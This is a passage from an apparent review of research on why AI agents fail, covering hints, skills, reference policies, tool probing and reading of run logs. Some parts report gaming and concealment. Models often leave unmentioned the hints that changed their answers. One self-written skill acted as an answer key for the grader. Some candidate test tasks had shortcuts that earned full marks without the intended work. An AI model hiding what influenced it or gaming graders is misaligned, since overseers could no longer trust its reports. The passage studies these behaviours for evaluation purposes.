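The change in the first row could easily be chance, but the changes in the next two are harder to dismiss. Roig found two differences in how the model worked. Without the hints, it sampled values from the database to check its assumptions in 15 of 480 attempts (3.1%), and 93.3% of those attempts succeeded. With the hints, it never did this in 480 attempts. It also began to capitalise values to match an assumed database format, searching for "Active" when the question said "active". Such errors rose by 13–16%.

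The loss of the checking habit can't explain much of the drop by itself. Checking had led to 14 correct answers, and even getting all of them wrong would lower the score by only 2.9 points. The capitalisation errors must have lowered it more, although looking at the actual values would have exposed them.

Roig thinks the instruction to examine the schema made the model rely on what databases usually look like. The note about zeros may also have contributed. Roig added it because models that got a correct zero often treated it as an error and changed their query. But a search for "Active" in a column that contains only "active" also returns zero, and in that case changing the query would have helped. Q602 introduced all three changes at once, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

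*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in coding agents that reuse notes from earlier tasks. With the notes, agents failed some tasks that they had solved without them. In some of these failures, notes about how to verify work made the agent too sure that its work was correct. In others, the agent applied a generally good practice where the new task required something else.

### More of the same hint

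A model that solves a problem with a short hint can fail when given a longer version of the same hint. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Hint Tuning*. They took long solutions written by Qwen3-4B-Thinking, cut them wherever the model paused to reconsider, and gave the opening pieces to its sister model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, adding one piece at a time. On 68–75% of problems, the second model's success came and went as the hint grew. On the other 25–32%, it kept succeeding once it had enough pieces to solve the problem.

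Longer hints still helped overall. Among problems that the model couldn't solve alone, it solved 23–33% with short hints and 33–60% with the full text. However, the model could solve a problem with five pieces of the hint and then fail it with six.

Fan and colleagues suggest that additional pieces can distract the model. Where they cut the text may also matter, because these solutions contain wrong turns that the first model later corrects, and a hint that ends between the mistake and the correction includes only the mistake. Fan and colleagues don't say that they removed solutions with wrong final answers. Some of the reversals are probably luck, since a model with a 90% chance of success at each of 20 lengths would get through all 20 without a failure only 12% of the time. The Othello task in RExBench is clearer evidence that a more detailed hint can hurt an agent, because a step-by-step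 hint turned five successes into five failures.

### Evidence that the agent could not do the work

All of these failures can look like a procedure gap, but they need different remedies. The record of a run often suggests which one occurred, and rerunning the task with one thing changed can test this.

| What went wrong | What the record shows | A test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never noticed the hint | It doesn't open the hint, or never refers to it after seeing it | Put the hint in the prompt |
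| It misjudged the hint's relevance | It mentions the hint and moves on, or follows a part meant for another case | Tell it which part applies |
| It misunderstood the hint | Its plan contradicts the hint | Reword the hint or add an example |
| It applied a step at the wrong moment | It takes the step before the conditions for it are met | Resume from just before that step, with only the next instruction |
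| It stopped checking | Checks that appear in unhinted runs are missing | Keep the hint and require the check |
| It couldn't implement the hint | It describes the hint correctly, tries it at the right point, sees that the result is wrong and can't fix it | Repeat from the same point several times |

Only the last row describes an agent that simply can't do the task, and a low hinted score can't establish that. The lower scores on InnovatorBench and the FlexAttention guide's failure to help could each have more than one of these causes.

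A successful run without the hint is especially informative because it shows that the agent can solve the task, though perhaps not by the method in the hint. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) applies this reasoning to skills. It attributes a problem to a skill only if another run, either without the skill or with a comparable one, solved the same task or solved it more efficiently. Across two benchmarks, this method identified 125 failed tasks and 182 cases in which the skill only made the work less efficient. The skills that caused failures usually looked suitable but led the agent to build a required part incorrectly or leave it out.

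Single runs vary, so a comparison like this needs several runs on each side. The agent's written reasoning helps in choosing which explanation to test first, but it may leave out what actually influenced the agent. For example, any of Yang and colleagues' models could be swayed by the microwave's eight appearances without mentioning them.

An easy experiment could settle why the hints lowered the score on Roig's database question. Evaluators could keep every hint in Q602 and add an instruction to look at the values in a column before searching it. If Qwen3 235B Instruct then matched or beat its unhinted score, it could already write the queries, and the hints had only stopped it from checking the values. If it saw "active" in the column and still searched for "Active", the problem would be in how it carried out the work.

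## How can missing knowledge be told apart from failed execution?

To make the best case that an agent failed for lack of information, evaluators can build the task around information it couldn't have had. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* takes this approach. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 51 of its 75 runs with a document of private conventions and none without it. Tian and colleagues also ran two smaller tests, one in which the document contained wrong values and one in which a second model had to recite the document's rules before using them. These tests are more useful for diagnosis than the main scores because they test why the document helped and why it sometimes didn't.

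### Tasks that depend on a private document

One of the fifteen tasks is to calculate a product's cost from the prices of its parts. The fictional company adds 12% overhead at every level of assembly, so a £100 part that goes through two levels ends up costing £125.44. An agent that added the overhead only once would get £112. The company also counts a missing price as zero and enters −1.00 where a parts list refers back to itself. An agent without the document can make a sensible choice on each of these points and still fail.

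Other documents in *Ignorance or Incompetence?* supply difficult but public algorithms, such as the Garman–Klass formula for estimating how much a share price fluctuates. An agent that fails without one of these documents may have lacked time or care as well as information.

The private values also mustn't appear anywhere else. The leak audit in *Ignorance or Incompetence?* scans the instructions and the task's files for those values and for any mention of the document. Nine of the fifteen tasks have scripts for this check, and a scan can miss a value that is worded differently. However, Opus passed none of its 75 runs without the document, and an obvious leak would probably have let it pass at least one.

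Opus failed 24 runs with the document. It passed eight tasks in all five runs and three tasks in none. Qwen3.6-Plus, the other model, never passed those three tasks either, so the tasks may be faulty or their documents inadequate. On the remaining four tasks, Opus passed 11 of 20 runs, so it could use the documents but not reliably. Its nine failures on these tasks are better candidates for a procedure gap than the 15 on tasks that neither model solved.

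A document can help for reasons other than the values in it, such as by prompting the agent to work more carefully. To test this, Tian and colleagues gave Opus a version of the product-cost document with almost the same length and structure but three wrong conventions. In that version, the overhead was 15%, a missing price became the average of the known prices of neighbouring parts, and a circular parts list counted as zero. Opus passed all five runs with the correct document and none of five with the wrong one.

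The result shows that the document had to be correct, but the zero was close to inevitable, because an agent fails whether it follows the wrong rules perfectly or ignores the document and guesses. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by calculating the answer that the wrong rules imply and checking whether the agent gave it. In the cost report from the first section, a memo with an overhead rate of 29% instead of 37% implies a total of £69,600. An agent that reports £69,600 has found the memo and applied its rate correctly.

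Tian and colleagues also cut one document, for a task about indexing publications, to a quarter of its length by removing the explanations and worked examples and keeping the conventions. Opus passed all five runs with either version, so it seems to have needed only the conventions on this task.

### Reciting the rules, then using them

Qwen3.6-Plus, running in a different harness, passed only 17 of 75 runs when given the documents. It failed all five runs of the product-cost task and all five of a task on scoring risk in contract clauses. It might have misunderstood the rules, been unable to do the calculation, or had trouble with the files and tools.

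Tian and colleagues therefore took away the files and tools and put the document into an ordinary conversation. They first asked Qwen to restate the document's private rules as structured data. There were four rules for the product-cost task and six for the contract task, including the points for certain keywords and the maximum score per clause. In the next message, they gave Qwen the task's instructions and data, asked for the final output and checked it against the reference solution. They ran ten separate conversations per task. Qwen recited every rule correctly and solved the task in all 20.

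Qwen recited the rules correctly and gave the right answer, so it could take the knowledge from the document and carry out the computation. If it had been unable to understand the document, it would have recited some rules wrongly. If it had understood the rules but couldn't do the calculation, it would have recited them correctly and then given a wrong answer, which is the result the test was designed to catch. Tian and colleagues conclude that the failures probably came from problems with some combination of finding files, using tools and producing output in the required form.

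Chance is an unlikely explanation. If both settings were equally difficult, all five failures in the 15 attempts at each task would occur in the agent runs only about once in 3,000 times.

But the test doesn't show whether Qwen read the document during the agent runs. If it never opened the file, it lacked the rules, even though it would have understood them. A developer could fix that by putting the rules in the prompt. If Qwen read the rules and calculated the right total but wrote it in the wrong format, the prompt would instead need clearer output instructions. The logs of the ten failed runs might show which of these happened.

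The test is also small, with two tasks and one model, and it changed several conditions at once. Qwen received the data in the conversation and didn't have to look for it. The contract task included only five contracts. Writing out the rules may itself have helped, because Qwen had just stated each one when it began the calculation. Many agent tasks wouldn't fit into a conversation. The publication task, for example, requires an agent to read a large set of web pages and build a network of co-authors.

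Evaluators could next restore the agent setting one part at a time. They could drop the recitation, then move the data into files, then move the document into a file, and finally require the agent to save its output. If Qwen began to fail when the document moved into a file, for instance, they would know that it had trouble finding or opening the file.

Similar tests would help interpret *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026), in which agents carry out requests by calling a company's software. Two versions of an agent received the correct specification for every request but completed only 26% and 36% of their runs. The paper attributes the remaining failures to execution. The logs partly support this, since one version made 15 calls with an invalid structure, six of them with invented codes. But both versions usually left out fields that the specification required, and an agent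 that had misunderstood the specification would do the same.

### A reference policy with the same information as the agent

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) compares the agent's decisions with those of a program that has access to the same observations, without giving the agent any extra information. The agent manages orders for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions affect its costs: customer demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The agent sees only indirect and often unreliable signs of these conditions, such as longer waits at the port. Each week it places an order and has to write down its reasons.

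The reference policy, as such a program is called, uses the same weekly reports to calculate how likely each hidden condition is. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest from a short list of actions. The agent's actions don't affect the hidden conditions, so both face exactly the same shocks. Deb and Krishnan also run a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level each week and ignores every warning sign. The agent's score is its saving over the simple rule, as a fraction of the reference policy's saving:

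skill = (simple rule's cost − agent's cost) / (simple rule's cost − reference policy's cost)

In one episode, the simple rule spent $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Sonnet spent $562 less than the simple rule, and the reference policy spent $2,169 less, so Sonnet's skill score was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. An agent that spends more than the simple rule scores below zero.

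Many benchmarks use a reference policy that can see the hidden conditions. Suppose such a policy had spent $6,000 in this episode. Sonnet spent $2,539 more, of which $932 would be the value of information it never had. The other $1,607 is how much more it spent than a program with the same reports. Evaluators couldn't separate these two amounts if they had only the better-informed policy for comparison, and they might blame the agent for failing to know what it couldn't have known.

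Sonnet could have misread the reports, or read them correctly and ordered badly, so even the fair comparison doesn't explain the $1,607. Deb and Krishnan therefore had another model, which was not shown the hidden conditions, list the problems the agent named in its weekly reasons. This gives a separate measure of what the agent believed.

| Model | Problems detected | Average delay (weeks) | Skill score | Episodes cheaper than the simple rule |
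|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The four models detected about the same share of problems, and the two with the lowest skill scores identified them first. So differences in detection can't explain the large differences in cost.

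Sonnet and DeepSeek each identified a shipping disruption correctly, but Sonnet then ordered too little and DeepSeek too much. During a long spell of port congestion, Sonnet counted 104 delayed units as stock that would soon arrive. It stopped ordering by sea and ended the episode with four weeks of empty shelves. During a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek paid for air freight, fixed its freight rate for four weeks and ordered 80 units, even though customers were buying about 20 a week and 117 units were already on the way.

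In the 15 episodes with lasting port congestion, the models ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks in which they had correctly named a problem. This rate doesn't necessarily reflect failed execution. Across all episodes, every model ran out of stock more often in the weeks it diagnosed correctly than in those it missed, presumably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. The rate was lowest for Grok and highest for Sonnet, the opposite of what we would expect if it measured skill.

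Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in acting on their beliefs. The evidence is good but incomplete. The reference policy is given the true probability that each problem will start or continue, while the agent gets only a description in words, so some of the shortfall may still be a knowledge gap. The detection measure records only whether the agent named a problem, so an agent that named every possible problem every week would have a perfect detection rate. It also doesn't test what the agent believed about the problem. DeepSeek may have recognised the canal closure but expected it to last for months, which would be an error of belief.

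Evaluators could test the conclusion more directly with a hinted run, in which they give DeepSeek the true state of all six conditions each week and the probabilities that the reference policy uses. If DeepSeek still did worse than the simple rule, its errors would have to come from how it uses the information.

### Three gaps in an agent's knowledge of its tools

Sometimes the agent could have found the missing information itself. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents that use unfamiliar tools. In one example, an agent has two tools, "open" and "read". The documentation explains that "read" needs a handle, but not what a handle looks like. The agent can discover that "open" returns the handle by trying the tools. Otherwise, it may keep giving "read" the file name.

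They define three gaps, each as a rate of failure at one step:

| Gap | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not investigated | Of the tool requirements whose documentation the agent has seen, the share it never investigates | It never tries "read" |
| Investigated without usable evidence | Of the requirements it investigates, the share for which it gets no usable evidence | It tries "read" on a file name and gets only an error |
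| Evidence not applied | Of the occasions when usable evidence exists and is relevant, the share on which the agent doesn't act correctly | A record shows that "read" needs the handle, but the agent uses the file name |

The last rate measures execution imperfectly, because an agent may not see evidence in its records when it acts, and it can also act correctly without having seen the evidence.

Mao and colleagues don't report measured rates for the three gaps, but they test a remedy. Before any tasks, a model tries out its tools in a sandbox and saves the responses. During a task, it receives up to three relevant excerpts at each step. On 800 tasks, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 41.75% to 49.75%. Among the 797 tasks with usable records, 121 changed from failure to success with the excerpts, and 58 changed from success to failure. These figures come from single runs, so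 chance accounts for some of both kinds of change, but the average gain was similar (6.3 points) in three further pairs of runs.

In one rescued task, the agent had to set a travel budget in dollars. It looked up the exchange rate both with and without the excerpts, but it converted the original 15,400 pounds to $22,000 only when it had them. Without them, it entered 15,400 as the budget. The success rate alone wouldn't show this, so Mao and colleagues also score whether each run obtained the responses the task required and used the right values in its calls.

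A control experiment compared success rates across several kinds of added text, all trimmed to the same length. DeepSeek attempted 800 tasks, and Qwen3-8B attempted a separate set of 400.

| Added text | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| Calls to the tools, without the responses | 36.4% | 38.9% |
| Records from other tools | 38.3% | 39.5% |
| The documentation again | 38.7% | 40.0% |
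| Calls with their responses | 40.0% | 43.0% |

For both models, the calls helped about four points more when they came with the responses. But Qwen gained 3.6 points just from a second copy of documentation it already had, more than half of its 6.6-point gain from the real records. An evaluator who compared only the first and last rows would attribute all 6.6 points to missing information.

Search agents allow a simpler version of this analysis because their logs record which documents they found. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) divides wrong answers into those where the agent never found the key evidence and those where it found at least some. For five of the six agents, 52–64% of wrong answers were of the first kind. These shares don't measure how many answers a better search would fix, since an agent that missed the evidence might have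 misread it even if it had found it.

### How much can a run's log explain?

Many diagnoses rely on a person or another model reading the log of a failed run and deciding where it went wrong. A log can contain hundreds of steps, and the decisive mistake may be near the beginning. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that language models can be unreliable judges of long logs, and that human labels are expensive and often ambiguous.

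One way to check an explanation of a failure is to treat it as a prediction about similar tasks. In *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model first explains the failure, for example that an agent calculated a total but stopped before saving the report. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that share the suspected trigger but differ in other details. If the original task used a spreadsheet, a sibling might use a database but still require a saved file. The same agent attempts these tasks, and a model judges whether it makes the same mistake.

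The search produced 239 explanations and tested 119 of them. Of those tested, 25 had fewer than three siblings, too few for a verdict. Of the other 94, 48 described errors that recurred in no sibling, 26 described errors that recurred in some siblings but fewer than two thirds, and only 20 described errors that recurred in at least two thirds, the criterion for a general behaviour of the agent. This criterion is fairly lenient, because an error counts as recurring in a sibling if it appears in any run of it. With three runs per sibling, an error that occurs in 30% of runs would appear in about two thirds of siblings.

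About half of these plausible explanations did not predict the agent's behaviour on new tasks. They may still be correct accounts of the original failures, which Huang and colleagues label "task-specific". But the explanations could be wrong, the failures could have been bad luck, or the new tasks might not have reproduced the conditions that caused them. The same model, GPT-5.6, wrote the explanations, built the tasks and judged the results, so its mistakes could affect every stage.

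Building valid tests was also difficult. Over 1,451 rounds of construction, automatic checks rejected 349 candidate tasks, and a reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed those checks. The most common fault was a shortcut that let an agent earn full marks without doing the intended work. Evaluators who write new tasks to confirm a diagnosis need to check them as carefully as the original benchmark.

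*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a way to test an explanation on the original task. The method reruns a suspected step many times from the same point and measures how much the outcomes change. If a different choice at that step often leads to success, the step probably mattered. The method has so far passed tests on artificial cases with known causes.

Logs are also unreliable evidence of whether a model used a hint. Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash maths and logic problems with the answer in the prompt and asked them to write out their reasoning. On competition maths, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 17.5% to 70.8% when the prompt included the answer as "restricted data", but it acknowledged the hint in only 3% of responses. So the hint must have changed about half the responses without the model mentioning it.

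The wording may have discouraged the model from acknowledging the hint, since it presented the answer as something the model wasn't meant to see. But when the hint attributed the answer to a professor, Gemini still never acknowledged it, even though its accuracy on the same problems rose from 68% to 94%. Gemini acknowledged the hint much more often when it was an equation that the model had to solve to get the answer, in 76–92% of responses depending on the problem set and equation. GPT-4o acknowledged such equations in at most 39% of responses. These are older models that worked without tools, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

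Evaluators can learn more from newer models that produce separate reasoning text, if they can read that text. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that 12 such models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the final answer acknowledged the hint.

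A mention of the hint is therefore good evidence that the model noticed it, but the absence of a mention is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. An agent's actions are more informative. If the agent has to open a file to read the memo, the log records whether it did, regardless of what the model writes about its reasons.

### The smallest set of controls

Evaluators need at least the four checks below to show that an agent failed because it lacked a particular piece of information. The middle column applies them to the cost report.

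| Check | In the cost report | Result that supports a knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the information and search for leaks | No memo, and no sign of the 37% rate in the other files | The agent fails |
| Put the correct information in the prompt | The memo with the 37% rate | It reports £72,800 |
| Replace it with a matching text that is wrong | The same memo with a 29% rate | It reports £69,600 |
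| Ask for the information directly, without documents | A question about the firm's overhead rate | It doesn't know |

Asking the model a direct question is useful mainly for public information, which it may have learned in training and failed to use. Evaluators don't need to ask about a rate they have just invented, because the model can't have learned it in training.

The information belongs in the prompt because Engländer and colleagues found that agents often ignore it when it is in a file. Extra runs with the memo in a folder would show how much worse the agent does when it has to find the memo itself. Dong and colleagues make a similar comparison between a skill that a person picked for the task and a library that the harness chooses from.

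But evaluators shouldn't compare runs in which the agent opened the memo with runs in which it didn't, because the agent decides when to open it and may do so more often on easy tasks or on hard ones. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study in which agents did better on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on tasks where they didn't. Yet on the tasks where they retrieved one, they did worse than when skills were switched off.

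A wrong value makes a good control when the answer depends on the exact value. For a method or a general rule, evaluators may need a text on the same subject that leaves it out, but it is hard to write one that has no effect. For example, the hints that Hong and colleagues compared with their rule hints explain how to represent each visual puzzle, which is useful in itself. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) tested skills for writing tasks against general advice of the same length, and for news writing the general advice changed the results too. The paper recommends advice about an unrelated activity for a control that can't help. Advice about the same activity is useful for the narrower purpose of testing whether the specific rules add anything to it.

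Each condition also needs enough runs to rule out chance. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* used five runs per condition. If three of those ten runs succeeded and the document made no difference, all three successes would still come from runs with the document about one time in 12. With ten runs per condition, six successes with the document and none without it would happen by chance less than once in 180 times.

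These checks can support a diagnosis of a knowledge gap, but they don't establish a procedure gap when the agent still fails. To establish a procedure gap, evaluators also need to know that the task is solvable and that the agent read and understood the information. The recitation test can help show that the agent understood it. Evaluators could add the two-by-two design described earlier to see whether the agent has both gaps.

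The agent's answers can reveal both problems even without that design. An agent that counts the repeated shifts will report £75,540 with the correct memo and £72,180 with the wrong one. It fails both times, so the pass rate doesn't show the memo's effect. The two answers differ by exactly 8% of the labour cost it used, which shows that it read the rate and applied it to the wrong total.

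## Does the diagnosis predict what will improve the agent?

If an agent fails because of a knowledge gap, supplying the missing information through search, written guidance, memory or training should recover much of the gain that the hint produced. So far, these remedies have worked best when people had already figured out the information and written it down, and have recovered much less when the agent had to derive it or ask for it.

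Where an experiment includes both a hint and a remedy, we can compare them directly:

recovered share = (score with the remedy − unhinted score) / (hinted score − unhinted score)

Suppose the finance memo raises an agent's success rate on cost reports from 30% to 60%. If a search tool raises it to 54% instead, the tool recovers 80% of the gain. If the tool raises it only to 33%, the diagnosis may still be right, because the tool may rarely find the memo. Recovering most of the gain doesn't prove the diagnosis either, since some remedies also improve how an agent works.

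### Training the hints into the model

In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) removed the hints from a model's prompt and trained it to behave as if they were still there. They used Llama-3.1-70B on ToolQA, a set of questions about databases and documents, and OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving email, calendars and spreadsheets. People wrote the hints, which explain strategies for each type of task and give examples of tool use.

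One copy of the model, the "teacher", does the tasks with the hints. Another copy, the "student", sees the same tasks with most of the hints removed, and training adjusts it to match the probability the teacher gives each next word. In the tests, the student gets no hints.

| Condition | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tool documentation only | 66.1% | 17.2% |
| Documentation and hints for this type of task | 96.9% | 89.1% |
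| Documentation and hints for all types in one prompt | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| Nothing in the prompt, after one round of training | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Nothing in the prompt, after three rounds | 97.9% | 90.3% |

After the first round of training, the student recovered 83% of the gain from hints on ToolQA and 91% on OfficeBench, even though it no longer had the tool documentation. It also did slightly better than the untrained model given every hint in one long prompt.

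After three rounds, the model scored slightly higher than it had with the original hints, a score that Alakuijala and colleagues had treated as an estimated upper bound. But for the later rounds, people studied the trained model's mistakes and wrote 32 new hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench, which added information, so the earlier score was no longer an upper bound.

Many of the new hints corrected poor execution, such as failing to remove duplicate values, which is the same error as counting shifts twice in the cost report. Training on hints can therefore close procedure gaps as well as knowledge gaps, and the final scores don't show which kind the model had at the start.

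The ToolQA test questions also follow the same templates as the training questions. On unseen templates, the trained model did slightly worse than GPT-4o with all the hints in its prompt (87.1%), which it had beaten on familiar templates. OfficeBench has no templates, so its 90.3% is a score on new tasks, though with familiar applications.

In *Fine-Tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills*, Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei (2025) automated most of this process for smaller models. GPT-4o wrote hints from an agent's failed runs, and the agent then attempted the training tasks with three relevant hints for each. The researchers trained the model on the successful runs, with the hints removed. Without hints, the trained models succeeded on up to 91% of simulated household tasks, compared with 79% for baseline agents. On a shopping benchmark, they scored up to 72, compared with 61 for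 the baseline.

Some of these hints probably contain no information that the model lacked. One is to make sure a container is open before putting an object inside. It probably worked as a reminder, like an instruction to name the pictures in Flavell's memory experiment, and training then made the reminder unnecessary. The gain also reflects both the hints and the practice on successful runs, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained a comparison model on successes achieved without hints.

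### Guidance from experts and from the agent itself

Training works only if someone already has the right information. SkillsBench compares expert guidance with guidance that agents write for themselves. Li and colleagues had three agents read each task and write skills for it without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Expert skills |
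|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

If the agents had knowledge gaps, we would expect skills they write themselves to add little, because a model can't write down a method it doesn't know. In one task, agents have to identify flood risks from river measurements. They passed 1.9% of the time without skills and 68.5% with an expert skill that named the standard statistical distribution and the code for fitting it. An agent that would choose the wrong distribution would presumably also recommend it in a skill it wrote itself.

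A knowledge gap doesn't explain why the agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues examined a small sample of runs to find the reason. In 10 of 12 runs in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so their content couldn't have affected the result. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used time the agent needed for the task. In one run, the agent had already produced a correct 3D file but left it in a temporary folder because its instructions prohibited solving the task at that stage.

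Some skills contained confident mistakes. One stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agent that followed it reported a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. This example is doubtful, because a later version of the benchmark's grader also accepts the millimetre interpretation. The clearest success was a skill that listed every page element the grader would check, which made it an answer key for that one task.

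The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much good self-written guidance could help. The size of the drop also depends on the version of the experiment. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, cites an earlier SkillsBench result in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents write their skills after seeing the task and use them immediately, so SkillsBench doesn't test lessons an agent has built up from earlier work.

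Automatic methods can do much better. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that starts from a generic skill and optimises it for the task. On SkillsBench, its agent passed 45.5% of the time with no skill, 56.4% with expert skills and 60.7% with the optimised ones. A person therefore doesn't have to write the missing guidance. But the optimised skills are specific to their tasks, and part of their advantage may not carry over to others.

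The agent also has to find and load good guidance. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance fell substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load and pick the useful ones from among others, even though the expert skills were always available. In Li and colleagues' study, agents usually opened the expert skills, but the tasks came with only the relevant ones. A developer who moves the same skills into a large company library may see a much smaller gain.

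Even the results with expert skills don't show what the agents were missing, because Li and colleagues had no control text of the same length. The private-convention tests described earlier, some of which use tasks adapted from SkillsBench, did include such a control.

### Hints from past runs

An agent can also get new information by attempting tasks and seeing what happens. *JEF-Hinter* (Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) turns records of past runs, both successful and failed, into short hints for agents that use websites. A second model picks out the decisive steps in a record and writes a hint about them. In one task, the agent kept losing its earlier selections in a list because it didn't hold down the Ctrl key, so the second model wrote a hint to hold it down.

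The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, on WorkArena-L1, a set of tasks in business software. The standard error is 0.01.

| Source of hints | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Software documentation | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Past runs | 0.48 | 0.68 |

GPT-5-mini also wrote the hints, using records of past runs, so it gained seven points from its own notes, whereas the SkillsBench agents lost points with the skills they wrote. One likely reason is that the records included the website's responses and the result of each run, feedback the SkillsBench agents didn't have when they wrote their skills.

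Human annotators wrote hints for only 16 difficult goals and concentrated on cases where the automatic hints had failed, so the lower score doesn't mean that their hints were worse than the automatic ones. Nekoei and colleagues also report no condition with hints from a reference solution, so we can't calculate the recovered share.

On one task, sorting a list of hardware, a better hint raised the agent's success rate from 10% to 70%. The weaker hint suggested clicking column headers, while the better one, produced when the hint writer focused on the decisive steps, gave the correct sequence in the filter panel.

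Hints from other tasks in the same software still raised scores on WorkArena-L1. On WebArena-Lite, a harder set of web tasks, the differences were within the margin of error.

### Learning from solved examples

In most of these experiments, a person or a second model turned experience into guidance. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents can learn from experience that stays in their own context. In one part, an agent attempts a mathematical problem that requires a program. It then receives either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code, and has to solve the same kind of problem with a new input.

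| Model | Answer, explanation and code | Answer alone | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 94% | 6% | 88 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 90% | 0% | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 34% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64% | 32% | 32 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 64% | 10% | 54 |
| Hy3 Preview | 44% | 0% | 44 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 36% | 0% | 36 |

Cheng and colleagues call this difference the "procedure gap", but here not knowing a method counts as a knowledge gap. When Qwen had the method, it could do the computation almost every time. This is a fairly easy test of execution, since an agent with working code may only need to change the input. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the code.

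The difference includes attempts that ended without an answer, for example because the agent reached the two-hour limit. GPT-5.4 answered only 23 of the 50 problems after being taught with the answer alone. On those 23, it scored 56.5% with no teaching, 73.9% with the answer and 95.7% with the explanation and code, so the answer alone recovered 44% of the full gain. Gemini recovered 55% and Qwen only 9%, each on the problems that the model answered in all three conditions. An agent that can reconstruct a method may need only a solved example, while another agent with the same knowledge gap needs to be taught the method.

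In AhaBench's puzzles, the agent reads a strange story and asks up to 20 questions to uncover the explanation. A second model, the host, has the solution and gives short, truthful answers. The score, out of 100, depends mostly on how much of the explanation the agent recovers and partly on how few questions it asks.

The agent works through seven stories in a row. For the first, it sees a complete set of good questions with their answers. For the next five, it sees only the first ten, eight, six, four and two questions, and for the last it sees none. After each story, it receives the solution and a record of the model questioning, which remain available for the later stories. Cheng and colleagues measure the gain on each story against a separate attempt with no hint and no earlier stories. They then calculate:

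withdrawal gap = average gain on the six hinted stories − gain on the unhinted story

| Model | Average gain with hints | Gain without a hint | Withdrawal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 38.87 | 2.80 | 36.07 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50.06 | 12.57 | 37.49 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 42.52 | 4.08 | 38.44 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 56.53 | 5.93 | 50.60 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48.32 | −3.84 | 52.16 |

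Qwen kept a quarter of its average hinted gain without a hint, and is the only model whose gain without a hint is clearly above zero. The other models' results are very uncertain because there were only seven stories. Kimi's are the least certain because only 37 of its 84 sequences were usable. A safety filter had blocked a violent story in some of the unusable sequences.

The gain without a hint is a better measure of learning than the withdrawal gap, which can be large even if the agent has learned something. Each story's hint reveals facts about that story that the agent can't learn from the six earlier ones. From those, it can only learn to ask better questions, such as whether an important object is really what it seems.

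Still, the agents could have obtained the missing facts from the host. Their scores fell mostly because their explanations were incomplete, not because they asked too many questions. Some agents kept testing an idea that the host had already rejected, and others stopped at the first plausible twist.

AhaBench's third part, in which agents run a vending business for a simulated year, includes examples of both kinds of gap. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro repeatedly bought products that were too big for the machine's small slots. It eventually stocked suitable products and recovered in three of five runs, but went bankrupt in the other two. Kimi K2.6 started with a profitable routine, but waited more and restocked less over time, and its earnings fell from $5.89 to $2.86 a day. Doubao seems to have lacked a rule about slot sizes, whereas Kimi failed to keep up work it had already done successfully.

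Cheng and colleagues propose an experiment to test the first diagnosis. Evaluators would save the state of the business just before the agent stocks the machine, run two copies of the agent from that point, and give only one of them the rule about slot sizes. If Doubao lacked only the rule, the copy that received it should choose suitable products.

### When the agent has to ask

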